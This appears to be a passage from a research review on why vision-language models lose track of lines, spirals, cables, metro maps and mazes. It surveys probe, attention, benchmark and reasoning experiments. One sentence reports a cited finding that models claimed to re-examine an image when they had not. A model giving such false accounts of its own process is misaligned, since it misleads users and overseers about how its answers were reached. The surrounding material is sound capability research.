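Tighter spirals also have more turns, so Swirl alone cannot prove that the neighboring line causes the errors. Hong and colleagues ran a simpler test on two small open models. They started with a straight line with four colored dots, then added a parallel line on one side, and then a second on the other. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 100% with the single line, 98% with one neighbor and 28% with two. InternVL3.5-8B's was 99%, 87% and 33%.

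The researchers then gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same drawings with other things in place of the neighboring lines. With colored shapes, black shapes or unconnected dots beside the line, its accuracy stayed at 98% or above. When lines connected the dots, with their colors and positions unchanged, accuracy fell to 28%. Clutter barely reduced accuracy unless it formed another line that the model could follow.

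But the two models failed in different ways. With two neighbors, Qwen3-VL-8B got the first dot wrong in 36% of cases, so about half of its failures began at the first dot. InternVL3.5-8B got the first dot right 94% of the time and lost the line afterwards, which makes it the clearer example of leaving a path.

Qwen3-VL-8B also made more errors when neighboring lines resembled the target. In another test with two neighboring lines, it scored 76.7% when the neighbors ran parallel to the target and repeated its colors in the middle. It scored about 95% when they differed in either direction or colors, and 99.7% when they differed in both. Masking the matching dot on a neighboring line raised accuracy in the hardest version from 76.5% to 90.0%, while masking an empty part of the image had no effect. This is direct evidence that the neighbor causes some of the errors.

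The size of the effect is hard to predict, though. Two parallel neighbors lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 72 points in the first test but by only about 5 in the different-color version of the second. Spacing or layout may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal vectors and found that information about the next dot was weaker when other lines were nearby.

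### Real cables and metro maps

Hong and colleagues also tested models on 24 photographs of tangled cables from HANDLOOM, a project that trains a program to trace cables for robots. They placed 30 colored dots along each target cable and asked the models to list them, this time with reasoning turned on. The models often began correctly, but the share of traces without a mistake fell steadily along the cable. Kimi K3 reached its 5,000-token limit without giving an answer.

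To see whether crossings were responsible, the researchers looked at stretches of cable away from any crossing. In one, the dots were red, green, brown, pink and yellow, and GPT-5.4 answered red, green, brown, blue and yellow. The researchers interpret such errors as moves to an adjacent cable. These individual examples do not show how often this happens. With 30 dots the colors also repeat, so a short run of matching colors could be a coincidence.

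In *TRACE*, a robotics group at Berkeley (Shivakumar, Ransing and colleagues, 2026) tested two other systems, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, on photographs of two to four identical white cables. The group asked each system to recolor every cable from end to end. Nano Banana Pro colored 37.5% of the cable length correctly and ChatGPT 19.5%. A robot then removed the objects lying on the cables and separated the cables where they were hard to tell apart. On the new photographs, Nano Banana Pro scored 34.8% and ChatGPT 26.8%.

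TRACE, the group's own tracing program, improved from 40.2% to 89.3% on the same scenes. The new photographs therefore contained enough information to trace most of the cable, but the general-purpose systems made little use of it. The comparison is not quite fair to those systems, because they had to produce an edited image. A system might follow a cable correctly but paint it badly, and any cable it invented scored zero.

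Hong and colleagues made 50 questions from 20 metro map images, some cropped from real maps and some artificial, and asked for the stations along a line of a given color. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 30 correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 29 and Kimi K3 answered 28, differences too small to rank them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 16 right, Qwen3-VL-235B got 9 and GLM-4.6V got 6.

On one artificial map, all six models failed to list the stations of the purple line, and three of them included Metu, a nearby station on another route. The colored lines should make these maps easier for models than a tangle of white cables. But models also have to match each station name to the right line, so some of the errors may come from reading the labels.

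### Crossings or close neighbors?

Neither of the two main studies could have found what the other did. TraversalBench keeps non-crossing parts of the path at least a symbol's width apart, so it contains few close parallel lines and cannot measure how much harm they do. Its distractor lines are a mild test because they are gray and the prompt warns about them. Hong and colleagues excluded crossings from their circuits and spirals, so those experiments show that models can fail without a crossing but do not measure how much a crossing adds to the difficulty.

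Both studies tested GPT-5.4 without reasoning, so their results can be roughly compared. It got 78.2% of the TraversalBench paths right, although most of them cross themselves. It got only 51.8% of the wires that never cross and 20.3% of the tightest spirals. Lines that run close together can apparently cause more errors than crossings. But the tasks also differ in other ways. In TraversalBench, the line between two symbols is always straight, and the model is given the number of symbols to list.

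Crossings still matter. The sudden drop at the first crossing is hard to explain otherwise, and Berman and Deng also found that each additional crossing reduced the odds of a correct answer. In their conference abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute the failures to competition from similar nearby lines. In their later version, they more cautiously treat nearby lines as a way to expose a weakness in the models, and say that the evidence doesn't identify the full mechanism.

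Newer models also have difficulty with busy drawings, but the available test does not separate the two causes. In *Visual Scaffolding*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to match the ends of several intersecting curves. GPT-5.5 got every pair right in 86.7% of images with three curves and 50.0% of those with six or seven. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 66.7% to 3.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.0% to 30.0%, though 77 of Gemini's 360 answers reached the length limit.

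Part of this decline is due to the scoring, since an image with seven curves has more pairs to get wrong. GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual pairs fell only from 91.1% to 77.4%. The images with more curves also had more crossings and a different layout, so the cause of this smaller decline is unclear.

The angle of a crossing may connect the two explanations. Shivakumar and colleagues report that their program handles steep crossings without trouble, because only one way out continues in the same direction. It has problems where cables cross at a shallow angle or lie in a dense bundle. Their scenes had an average of 12 to 40 crossings, of which only two to five were shallow. At a shallow crossing, two cables run almost side by side before and after they meet, much like neighboring turns of a tight spiral, so each looks like a continuation of the other.

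If vision-language models behave the same way, crossings and close neighbors are two versions of one problem, in which more than one line fits what is visible nearby. But the models may also fail at steep crossings that a specialized program handles easily. TraversalBench has thousands of paths with crossings and could help show whether they do, but Petrova and colleagues do not break down their results by angle.

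## Where inside the model is the path lost?

Researchers have offered four main explanations, each placing the fault at a different point in the model. The vision encoder may never represent which pieces of line belong together. The encoder may represent this well enough, but the language model may fail to read the result. The route may lose too much detail when the model turns it into words. Or the model may not go back to the image when the path becomes ambiguous. Researchers can check some of this by looking inside open models, but for closed models such as GPT-5.4, they have only the answers and whatever reasoning the company reveals.

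### What a linear probe can prove

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors without changing the model itself. For example, to test whether the vector for one dot on a line contains the color of the next dot, researchers run several hundred drawings through the model and pair the dot's vector from each drawing with the correct color. From these pairs, the classifier learns a set of weights for each color. It makes a prediction by computing a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each color and choosing the color with the highest total. If it beats chance on new drawings, the vector contains information about the next color in a form that this simple calculation can extract.

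A high probe score does not show that the model uses this information. The probe trains on a single question, sometimes with thousands of labeled examples, while the model has to answer from a prompt. A probe can also pick up a pattern in the drawings that has little to do with the question. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a paper on how models compare images, cites a finding that probes can overstate how much a model relies on visual information unless researchers also test the model without the image.

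Low scores are also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a more complicated form or in the vectors of other patches. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares each probe with 1,000 copies trained on randomly shuffled answers, which show what score to expect when there is nothing to learn. When a probe does no better than these copies, the paper concludes only that the probe recovered little, because the information may still be present.

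### Probing for the next dot

Hong and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL-8B on their drawings of a straight line with parallel neighbors. The model's tracing accuracy is 100% with no neighbors, 98% with one and 28% with two. For the probes, they used 400 drawings of each kind and averaged the encoder's vectors over a square of 3 × 3 patches around each dot on the target line. One probe predicted the color of that dot from the average, and another predicted the color of the next dot along the line.

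The probe for the current dot was right 100% of the time in all three conditions. The probe for the next dot was most accurate near the end of the encoder, at 57.0% with no neighbor, 48.4% with one and 36.6% with two. Chance is 14.3%. The encoder therefore represents what is at each dot clearly, but its representation of where the line goes next weakens as other lines appear. This weakening happens before the language model receives anything. InternVL3.5-8B showed the same pattern.

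The scores for the next dot were even lower at the first layer of the language model, at 41.1%, 34.0% and 25.3%. This drop does not prove that information is lost between the encoder and the language model, because the encoder probe used 48 × 48 pixels around each dot, while the language model's vector for a dot covers only 32 × 32.

Hong and colleagues also ran the probe on the drawings where other things replaced the neighboring lines. The table shows the probe's scores alongside the model's tracing accuracy.

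| Beside the target line | Next-dot probe (%) | Tracing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0 | 100 |
| Black shapes | 55.6 | 99 |
| Colored shapes, random positions | 49.4 | 100 |
| Colored shapes, aligned | 48.7 | 98 |
| One parallel line with dots | 48.4 | 98 |
| Colored dots without lines | 46.6 | 99 |
| Two parallel lines with dots | 36.6 | 28 |

Adding unconnected colored dots lowered the probe's score from 57% to 47%, about half of its 20-point drop, but had almost no effect on the model's tracing. Hong and colleagues expected some loss, because the probe predicts a color and other colors nearby can interfere. When the same dots were joined into two lines, the probe lost another 10 points and tracing collapsed. The probe score is clearly related to tracing but predicts it poorly.

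The first row of the table is also odd because the model was right every time, yet the probe found the next color only 57% of the time. The small training set, about 960 examples per probe, may partly explain the probe's low accuracy. The model may also have another way to get the answer. When a straight line is the only thing in the picture, the language model can order the dots by position, without any record of which dot connects to which.

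Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that language models can do this sort of repair. They studied three models with CLIP-based encoders and blocked some of the attention through which vectors exchange information. When the encoder's vectors contained less context, the language model could largely make up for it. A weak encoder signal therefore doesn't always cause failure, but in Qwen3-VL-8B, whatever made up for the weak signal on the lone line no longer worked once there were two neighbors.

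The probe also cannot explain the failures that began at the first dot, because a weak link between dots would not cause them. These made up about half of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures with two neighbors. InternVL3.5-8B made few such errors, so its results fit the weak-link explanation better.

### Attention to the wrong line

A second set of measurements compares the right continuation with the wrong one directly. Hong and colleagues took their drawings in which the neighboring lines resemble the target to different degrees. In each layer of the encoder, they measured the attention from the target's second dot to its third dot. They then subtracted the average attention from the same dot to the second dots on the two neighboring lines:

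attention margin = a(2 → 3) − ½ [a(2 → n₁) + a(2 → n₂)]

Here *a* is attention, 2 and 3 are dots on the target line, and n₁ and n₂ are the dots on its neighbors. A positive margin means that attention favors the right continuation. The similarity margin applies the same idea to the dots' vectors. It is the similarity between dots 2 and 3, minus the similarity between dot 2 and the neighboring dot most like it.

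Both margins were smallest when the neighbors ran parallel to the target and repeated its colors, and largest when they differed in both respects. These differences appeared in the early and middle layers of the encoder for the attention margin, and in both the encoder and the language model for the similarity margin.

Color alone could explain part of this, because in the hardest drawings the second dot on each neighbor has the same color as the second dot on the target. Two red dots tend to have similar vectors even in a network that keeps their lines separate. The masking experiment is better evidence. Hiding the neighbor's dot gained 13.5 points in the hardest drawings, 3 to 4.5 points when the neighbors differed from the target in color or angle, and nothing when they differed in both.

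The researchers repeated the attention measurement on photographs of tangled cables, using a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering. Even away from crossings, attention often went to dots on adjacent cables instead of clearly favoring the next dot on the correct cable. But this comparison is biased against the model because it compares the correct dot with the three nearby dots that received the most attention, some of which would receive high attention by chance.

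Larger encoders scored about the same as smaller ones on the next-dot probe. Hong and colleagues ran it on encoders with 302 and 411 million parameters from the Qwen3-VL family, and with 151 and 545 million from Gemma 4. Neighboring lines lowered the scores for all four. Enlarging the whole Qwen3-VL model from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters brought only modest gains on the spirals, and these shrank as the turns got closer together. Greater size alone does not seem to be enough for a model to learn which pieces of line connect, at least with the way these families are trained.

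### When the encoder does hold the answer

Other researchers have used probes to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues followed up on BlindTest with two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5-Vision. They used two tasks, counting how often a red and a blue line touch and deciding whether two circles touch. They averaged each image's patch vectors into a single vector and trained a probe on the result.

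The probes were at least 99.47% accurate before the projector and at least 99.58% accurate after it. The full models scored 33.14% and 37.78% on the lines, where chance is 33.33%. They scored 73.21% and 83.63% on the circles. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language model receives the information it needs but fails to turn it into a correct answer.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on six visual tasks, such as choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. Vision-language models often scored no better than chance, even though the vectors from their own encoders were good enough to solve the tasks. Probes at every layer of the model were about as accurate as those on the encoder, so the information mostly did not fade along the way. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat. The models' multiple-choice answers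 also resembled those they gave without seeing the image. Fu and colleagues therefore place the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret what the encoder passes on.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, when the task was to separate an image into its parts, visual information built up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. A language model may therefore improve the visual information it receives from the encoder and then lose much of it shortly before answering.

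*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple geometry questions, provides a third set of probes. The researchers trained probes on a CLIP encoder for eight yes-or-no tasks, including whether points lie on one line and whether two lines are parallel, with 10,000 training images per task. The probes averaged 92.6% on complete drawings. The paper also reports 97.4%, but for encoders that the researchers retrained on the tasks, so that figure does not show what the original encoder contained. Results varied by task, from 68% on perpendicular lines to 100% on right angles.

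Abdullaeva and colleagues argue that the geometry is present in the CLIP encoder but language models do not access it. Their comparison is indirect because not all the vision-language models they tested use that encoder. Some of the models also had no trouble with certain tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100% at judging whether points lie on one line when given the complete drawing, but 63% on parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles combined.

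### Why both sets of probes can be right

The probes require different information from the encoder. In BlindTest, each of the two lines has three fixed points, at the left edge, the middle and the right edge. The lines cross between two of these points only if their order changes, for example if blue is above red in the middle and below it at the right edge. The number of crossings therefore depends on which line is higher at each of the three points. The lines also have different colors, so a network can get the count right without following either line.

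The same is true of most of the other tasks. Whether two circles touch depends on the gap between them, and whether two lines are parallel depends on their directions. These are facts about a small region or a few positions, and training on ordinary images can teach an encoder to record them.

To represent the next dot on a path, the encoder has to use the line between the dots, because redrawing the connections would change the right answer without changing how any dot looks. When there is only one line, position is a good guide to which dot comes next. The next-dot probe gets weaker when there are similar lines on both sides. Several dots are then equally plausible by position and appearance, and only the drawn line shows which one is next.

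*NoReGeo* hints that CLIP is poor at relating separate points. When Abdullaeva and colleagues removed the lines and showed only the labeled points, the accuracy of probes trained on complete drawings fell from 92.6% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on drawings of only the points reached just 72.9%. They attribute this to CLIP's reliance on overall shape. A tangle of similar cables has no distinctive overall shape that would show which plug goes to which lamp.

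The studies also differ in method. The BlindTest probe used an average of the whole image, while the next-dot probe used only the area around one dot. If information about the route is spread over many patches, the next-dot probe would miss it. So for line tracing, the encoder is the best-supported source of the failure, but this is not proven. The language model may also add errors, since it clearly fails to use information from the encoder on easier tasks.

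### Is language the bottleneck?

Chen and colleagues explain the BabyVision results with what they call the "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models translate an image into a language-like form before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words cannot express. This form can capture "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a cable. While a person can keep following one curve, a model turns it into a series of instructions such as "left, then down", and at a crossing several lines may fit those instructions equally well.

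Chen and colleagues infer this from the reasoning that models wrote when they failed, without measuring anything inside the models. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. They also point out that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles raised a small model's overall score by 4.8 points but lowered its tracking score by 1.2 points. They attribute the drop to tracking being especially hard to put into words, but it amounts to one question out of 83.

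Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. The tests with colored dots ask only for color names, which are easy to express, and information about the next dot gets weaker inside the encoder, before the model produces any text. If words were the only obstacle, systems that draw their answers should do better. Chen and colleagues gave three image generators a version of BabyVision in which the system marks the solution on the picture. None solved any of the 18 mazes or 12 Connect the Lines puzzles. Poor drawing could explain some of those failures, but there is no sign that avoiding words helps.

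*VLMs Need Words* (2026) tests the role of language more directly, using shapes instead of lines. Models matched named shapes much better than unnamed ones, although probes found enough information in the vectors to match both. Teaching the models made-up names for the unnamed shapes closed much of the gap. A model that knows a shape's name can match by label without comparing the shapes in detail. These results support the idea that models rely on words where they can.

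Models trained directly on the matching task did even better than those that learned names. The weakness may therefore lie in what models have learned to do, and different training could change it.

If this is right, a model should follow "the red wire" more easily than one of ten identical black wires, which is what Berman and Deng found. But color would also make the wires easier for the encoder to distinguish, so we cannot tell from this result which explanation is right.

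### Keeping features with the right object

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, trace many failures to the *binding problem*, the problem of keeping each feature, such as a color, attached to the right object. A visual system that represents several objects at once with the same resources can mix up their features. For example, people who have to answer too quickly sometimes report a red square when the picture contains a green square and a red circle. They normally avoid this by attending to one object at a time.

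Campbell and colleagues tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, the models always found a green circle among red ones, however many red circles there were. In another, they looked for a green L among red L's and green T's, so neither color nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. In a third test, the models described scenes of colored shapes, and they made the most errors when many of the objects shared a color or a shape with others.

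None of these tests involves following a line, so they bear on tracing only by analogy. In both cases, similar neighbors cause more errors than different ones, and the number of things in the picture matters less than how much they have in common. In a tight spiral, however, every dot has its own color, and models can usually name the dots correctly. Their mistakes are about which stretch of line a dot belongs to. These are binding errors in a broader sense, because the feature a model must bind to each dot is the path it belongs to.

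Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models keep track of objects by their positions. Each position is in effect a label that binds an object's features together, and the researchers traced binding errors to failures of this system. Such a system suits separate objects, each in its own place, but a long cable occupies many places and comes close to other cables in some of them, so no single position can identify it. They did not test lines, but this could explain how a model locates every dot and still loses the connection between them.

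### Does the model look again?

A person can look again at a confusing stretch of line with the question in mind. In the original BlindTest paper, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggested that models fail because the encoder processes the image without the question, a design known as "late fusion". A model that knew it had to check the gap between two circles might extract better information about that gap. Their later probes are evidence against this explanation for the circles, because the vectors contained the answer even though the encoder had never received the question. The explanation is more plausible for a tangle of cables, because the encoder would have to record the course of every cable without knowing which one the question is about.

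The language model can still access the image vectors each time it writes a word. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that models often hold reliable visual evidence but underuse it. Its method uses attention in the model's deeper layers to find the relevant regions of the image, then highlights them. This improved accuracy in four model families without any training, which suggests that the models had found the right place in the image but failed to use it. With a line, though, the relevant region is the whole route, and a model would need to know the route before it could highlight it.

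A model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it looked at the image again. Models use phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" more often when reasoning about tight spirals, but these phrases do not show whether attention returned to the line. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so.

Looking again would also help only if the vectors showed clearly where each short piece of line leads, so that the language model could follow the path one piece at a time. The standard encoder runs once, so the vectors stay the same, and any ambiguity in them between two neighboring lines remains however often the model looks. Hong and colleagues measured attention between dots inside the encoder, which doesn't show whether the language model attends along the line. To find that out, researchers would have to record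 its attention to the image as it writes each color.

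## Does reasoning at length in text make up for the failure?

Many vision-language models can write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. This text is measured in reasoning tokens, and some developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into it. In principle, a model can use the text to keep its place along a line. Reasoning has taken the best models from mostly wrong to almost always right on mazes made of square cells, but on drawn lines it has helped one or two models a lot and the rest much less.

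### MazeBench

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 maze images in the style of an old video game. Each maze is a grid of 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 cells containing a player, a treasure, walls, and traps that also block the way. The model must say whether the player can reach the treasure and, if so, give the length of the shortest route and its moves (up, down, left, right). An answer counts only if every part is right. The models had no tools. The first runs took place in March 2026, and runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 followed in April.

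The table gives the number of mazes solved out of the 100 in the main set. The other ten are much harder.

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, solved 79 mazes, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 53. On their default settings, Qwen 3.5 Flash solved 15 and Qwen 3.5 Plus solved 11.

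Of the 100 mazes, 28 have no route, so always answering "no route" would score 28. GPT-5.5 without reasoning scores lower because it nearly always reports a route. In a group of 14 mazes with no route, it got 2 right without reasoning and all 14 with medium reasoning effort. To establish that no route exists, a model has to rule out every branch, which it can hardly do in a single step.

The "no reasoning" column means different things for different companies. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 produced about 100 tokens per maze, roughly the length of the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 900 because it wrote out its working, even though the prompt asked only for the answer.

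Rodríguez Salgado also reports the number of tokens used per solved maze, which ranges from 1,096 for GPT-5.5 at low effort to 22,818 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each figure is the total number of tokens a model used, including those on mazes it got wrong, divided by the number of mazes it solved. Both models used around 1,000 tokens per maze attempted, but Opus's figure is much higher because it solved only four. Gemini 3 Flash wrote more, about 8,000 tokens per maze attempted.

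### A maze solved in writing

Where its reasoning is visible, the model first copies the maze into text, row by row, and then looks for a route in the copy. In the small example below, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is an open cell.

```
         1  2  3  4
row 1    S  .  #  G
row 2    #  .  #  .
row 3    .  .  .  .
row 4    .  #  #  .
```

Breadth-first search (BFS) is a standard way to find a shortest route. It lists every cell one move from the start, then every new cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Below, (3,2) means row 3, column 2.

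| Moves from start | New cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) |
| 1 | (1,2) |
| 2 | (2,2) |
| 3 | (3,2) |
| 4 | (3,1), (3,3) |
| 5 | (4,1), (3,4) |
| 6 | (2,4), (4,4) |
| 7 | (1,4), the goal |

Going back from the goal through the cells that led to it gives the route: right, down, down, right, right, up, up.

Once the grid is written out as text, the model no longer needs the picture. The text contains the map, the cells already reached and their distances, so the model only has to check a few neighboring cells to write each new line. It can continue the search for as many lines as the maze requires.

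But the search uses the copy, including any mistakes in it. If the model reads the wall at (1,3) as open, it will find a three-move route that goes straight through that wall. If it reads the open cell at (3,3) as a wall, its copy will have no route, and it will wrongly report that the maze has none. A mistake at (4,1) would do no harm, because that cell is a dead end. Bigger mazes give more chances for a harmful mistake.

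Rodríguez Salgado found mistakes of this kind in the Claude models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 read an 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10, wrote out all ten rows and searched them. It read a 9 × 9 maze with no route as 11 × 11 and gave a 14-move path that ran through walls. It even read an empty 5 × 5 grid as 7 × 7. In all three cases it added two rows and two columns, which suggests a systematic counting error.

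Rodríguez Salgado calls the models' method "effectively BFS in prose", but the published excerpt looks less orderly. Opus tries one whole route, runs into a wall, tries another, counts its moves, compares it with two more and settles on 11. This kind of trial and error can miss the shortest route, and it becomes impractical in a large maze because the number of possible routes is enormous, whereas proper BFS lists each cell only once.

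The difference matters for the ten hardest mazes, which have 20 × 20 cells and shortest routes of 28 to 42 moves. GPT-5.5 with medium effort solved four. Three of those four have no route, so always answering "no route" would have scored three. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to searches that outgrow the 8,192-token limit. But that limit allows about 20 tokens for each of the 400 cells, which is probably enough for a compact breadth-first search, and only two of the six failures hit it. In another, the model reported that no route existed when there was one of 41 moves. In the remaining three, it gave the right length but a path that did not match the answer key. Some of those paths may have been valid, because the key lists at most 50 shortest routes per maze and an unlisted one counts as wrong.

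### Reading the grid or searching it?

To find out which stage fails, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as text instead of the image. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 of the 100 mazes from text and 2 from images, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 from text and 31 from images. The published comparison gives Sonnet's image score as 6, but that run had reasoning switched off.

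These models can search a maze in text about as well as GPT-5.4 can solve one from an image. They mostly fail because they misread the image and then search the wrong maze, and more reasoning cannot fix that unless the model rereads the image correctly. They also make some search errors. Sonnet failed 20 mazes and Opus failed 10 even when every cell was given correctly.

The form of the text matters too. Das and Dube (2026) tested language models on mazes of 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 cells. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of them from an adjacency list, which gives each cell's connections. It solved only 16% to 34% when the maze came in a visual grid format, where it had to work out the connections itself.

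Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to planning instead. Without reasoning, both models solve all eight nearly empty mazes but only one or two of the 15 in a group with more walls. Success on the nearly empty mazes is weak evidence for this explanation, because a model can solve them without locating any walls. Better evidence is that both models solve over 85% of all the mazes when they reason. They get the same image either way, so the positions of the walls must be available to them, but without reasoning they lack a way to use them.

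Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested more systematically where each model first fails. Their benchmark uses mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked cells and one bad push can make it unsolvable. Separate questions test whether a model can name what is in a cell, give the cell's row and column, predict the result of one move, and keep track of the player over 5 to 20 moves. The model gets every board both as an image and as text. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the model had to give the whole plan in one response.

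| Model | Maze, image | Maze, text | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 | 98.7 | 82.2 | 80.0 | Planning |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3 | 82.2 | 61.8 | 66.2 | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8 | 48.9 | 1.3 | 8.9 | Reading the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 15.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Applying the rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.2 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Applying the rules |
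| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | Applying the rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Applying the rules |

Replacing the image with text changes little for the two strongest models, so reading the board does not limit them. Gemini 3.8 Flash has little room to improve on mazes. Both models do worse on Sokoban as plans get longer.

Four of the open models could not reliably predict the result of one move, even from text. Three of them knew the rules: when Zhang and colleagues told them what was in the two cells ahead of the player, they were right 89% to 98% of the time. But they could not find those two cells on the board. Predicting a move apparently takes these models several written steps, although it seems to need only one glance. Qwen3-8B, a language model without vision, predicted 85.7% of the moves correctly with reasoning on and 22.3% with it off, where guessing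 gives 20%.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking does reason, and it can recognize much of a board in an image, but it loses count of the cells. It gave the right row and column for 83.3% of marked Sokoban cells when the board was presented as text, but only 23.3% when it was presented as an image. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the image raised its accuracy on images to 75.4% and the share of mazes it solved from 13.8% to 38.7%.

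Zhang and colleagues then tested this diagnosis by training only the model's visual part to read boards. The model then solved 67.1% of the mazes from images, although the training included no mazes. After similar training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct located every cell correctly but still solved almost no Sokoban puzzles because it could not apply the moves.

Strong models also rely on a visible grid. On maze boards with flat colors and no lines between the cells, GPT-6.1 gave the right position for 43.3% of cells. Adding row and column numbers brought its accuracy back up to 88.8%.

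### Lines that have no cells to copy

A cable or a spiral has no rows and columns. To reason about one in text, a model must describe it in some other way that shows which piece connects to which.

Hong and colleagues turned reasoning on for Swirl, their test with eight colored dots on a spiral. The table shows the results for the tightest spirals. The two accuracy columns come from sets of 100 and 200 drawings, so small differences between them mean little.

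| Model | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Reasoning tokens, loose spirals | Reasoning tokens, tight spirals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3 | 72.5 | 501 | 3,443 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.3 | 68.0 | 557 | 1,337 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.7 | 19.5 | 2,565 | 4,631 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 657 | 1,311 |
| GLM-4.6V | 1.0 | 0.0 | 477 | 854 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 390 | 537 |

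Hong and colleagues report a gain of 55.5 points for GPT-5.4 and describe most of the other models' gains as limited. Gemini 3 Flash seems to gain about 20 points, which is not negligible, and Kimi K3 about 11. The other three remain at or near zero.

All six models wrote more about tight spirals than loose ones, although the task and the number of dots were the same. Several also changed their method. On loose spirals, GPT-5.4's reasoning summaries describe going from one dot to the next. On tight ones, they describe an inner, a middle and an outer ring, and attempts to work out how the rings join. Kimi K3 estimates the pixel coordinates of the center and sorts the dots by their distance from it. Hong and colleagues counted words associated with rings, angles and coordinates, and these became more frequent on tighter spirals for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat the count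 as a rough indicator, partly because some companies show only a summary of the reasoning.

Because a spiral moves steadily outward, the model can sort the dots by distance from the center to get their order along the line without following it. But this shortcut needs accurate coordinates. In one trace, Kimi K3 placed the first two dots 27 and 32 pixels from the center. If those dots lay on opposite sides of the center, a three-pixel error in the center's position could reverse their order.

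So GPT-5.4's large gain may reflect the geometry of spirals more than an ability to trace lines. A tangled cable has no center and no formula that puts its pieces in order. Hong and colleagues also used reasoning in their tests on real cables and metro maps, but they did not publish scores without it, so we cannot tell how much reasoning helped there.

Rechecking sometimes works on the metro maps. On one artificial map, GPT-5.4 first followed the black line to the wrong station, then reconsidered the shape of the loop and corrected itself. GLM-4.6V repeatedly questioned its order of stations on the same map but didn't fix it. On a map of Los Angeles, GLM-4.6V stopped partway along the purple line, checked its list of stations, and confirmed it even though it was incomplete. All six models wrote longer reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-5.4 averaged 2,528 tokens when wrong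 and 793 when right. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model probably writes more when a map is difficult.

### More reasoning, fewer answers

Petrova and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 without reasoning to GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons, on 480 hard drawings from TraversalBench, where the path crosses itself. The drawings had 13, 15 or 17 markers, many crossings and winding paths. GPT-5.4 got 47.3% of them completely right, and GPT-5.4 Pro got 57.5%.

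This ten-point gain combines two very different numbers. GPT-5.4 Pro returned an answer for only 60.4% of the drawings, but 95.2% of those answers were correct. Longer paths mainly made it answer less often:

| Markers on the path | Answered (%) | Correct when answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 84.4 | 97.0 |
| 15 | 51.9 | 92.8 |
| 17 | 45.0 | 94.4 |

GPT-5.4 Pro may well have answered the easier drawings, so 95.2% is not a fair estimate for the whole set. But selection cannot explain all of its advantage over GPT-5.4. Even if all of GPT-5.4's correct answers were on the drawings that GPT-5.4 Pro answered, GPT-5.4 would have scored 78% on them. Reasoning, or some other difference in the Pro version, therefore added at least 17 points on those drawings.

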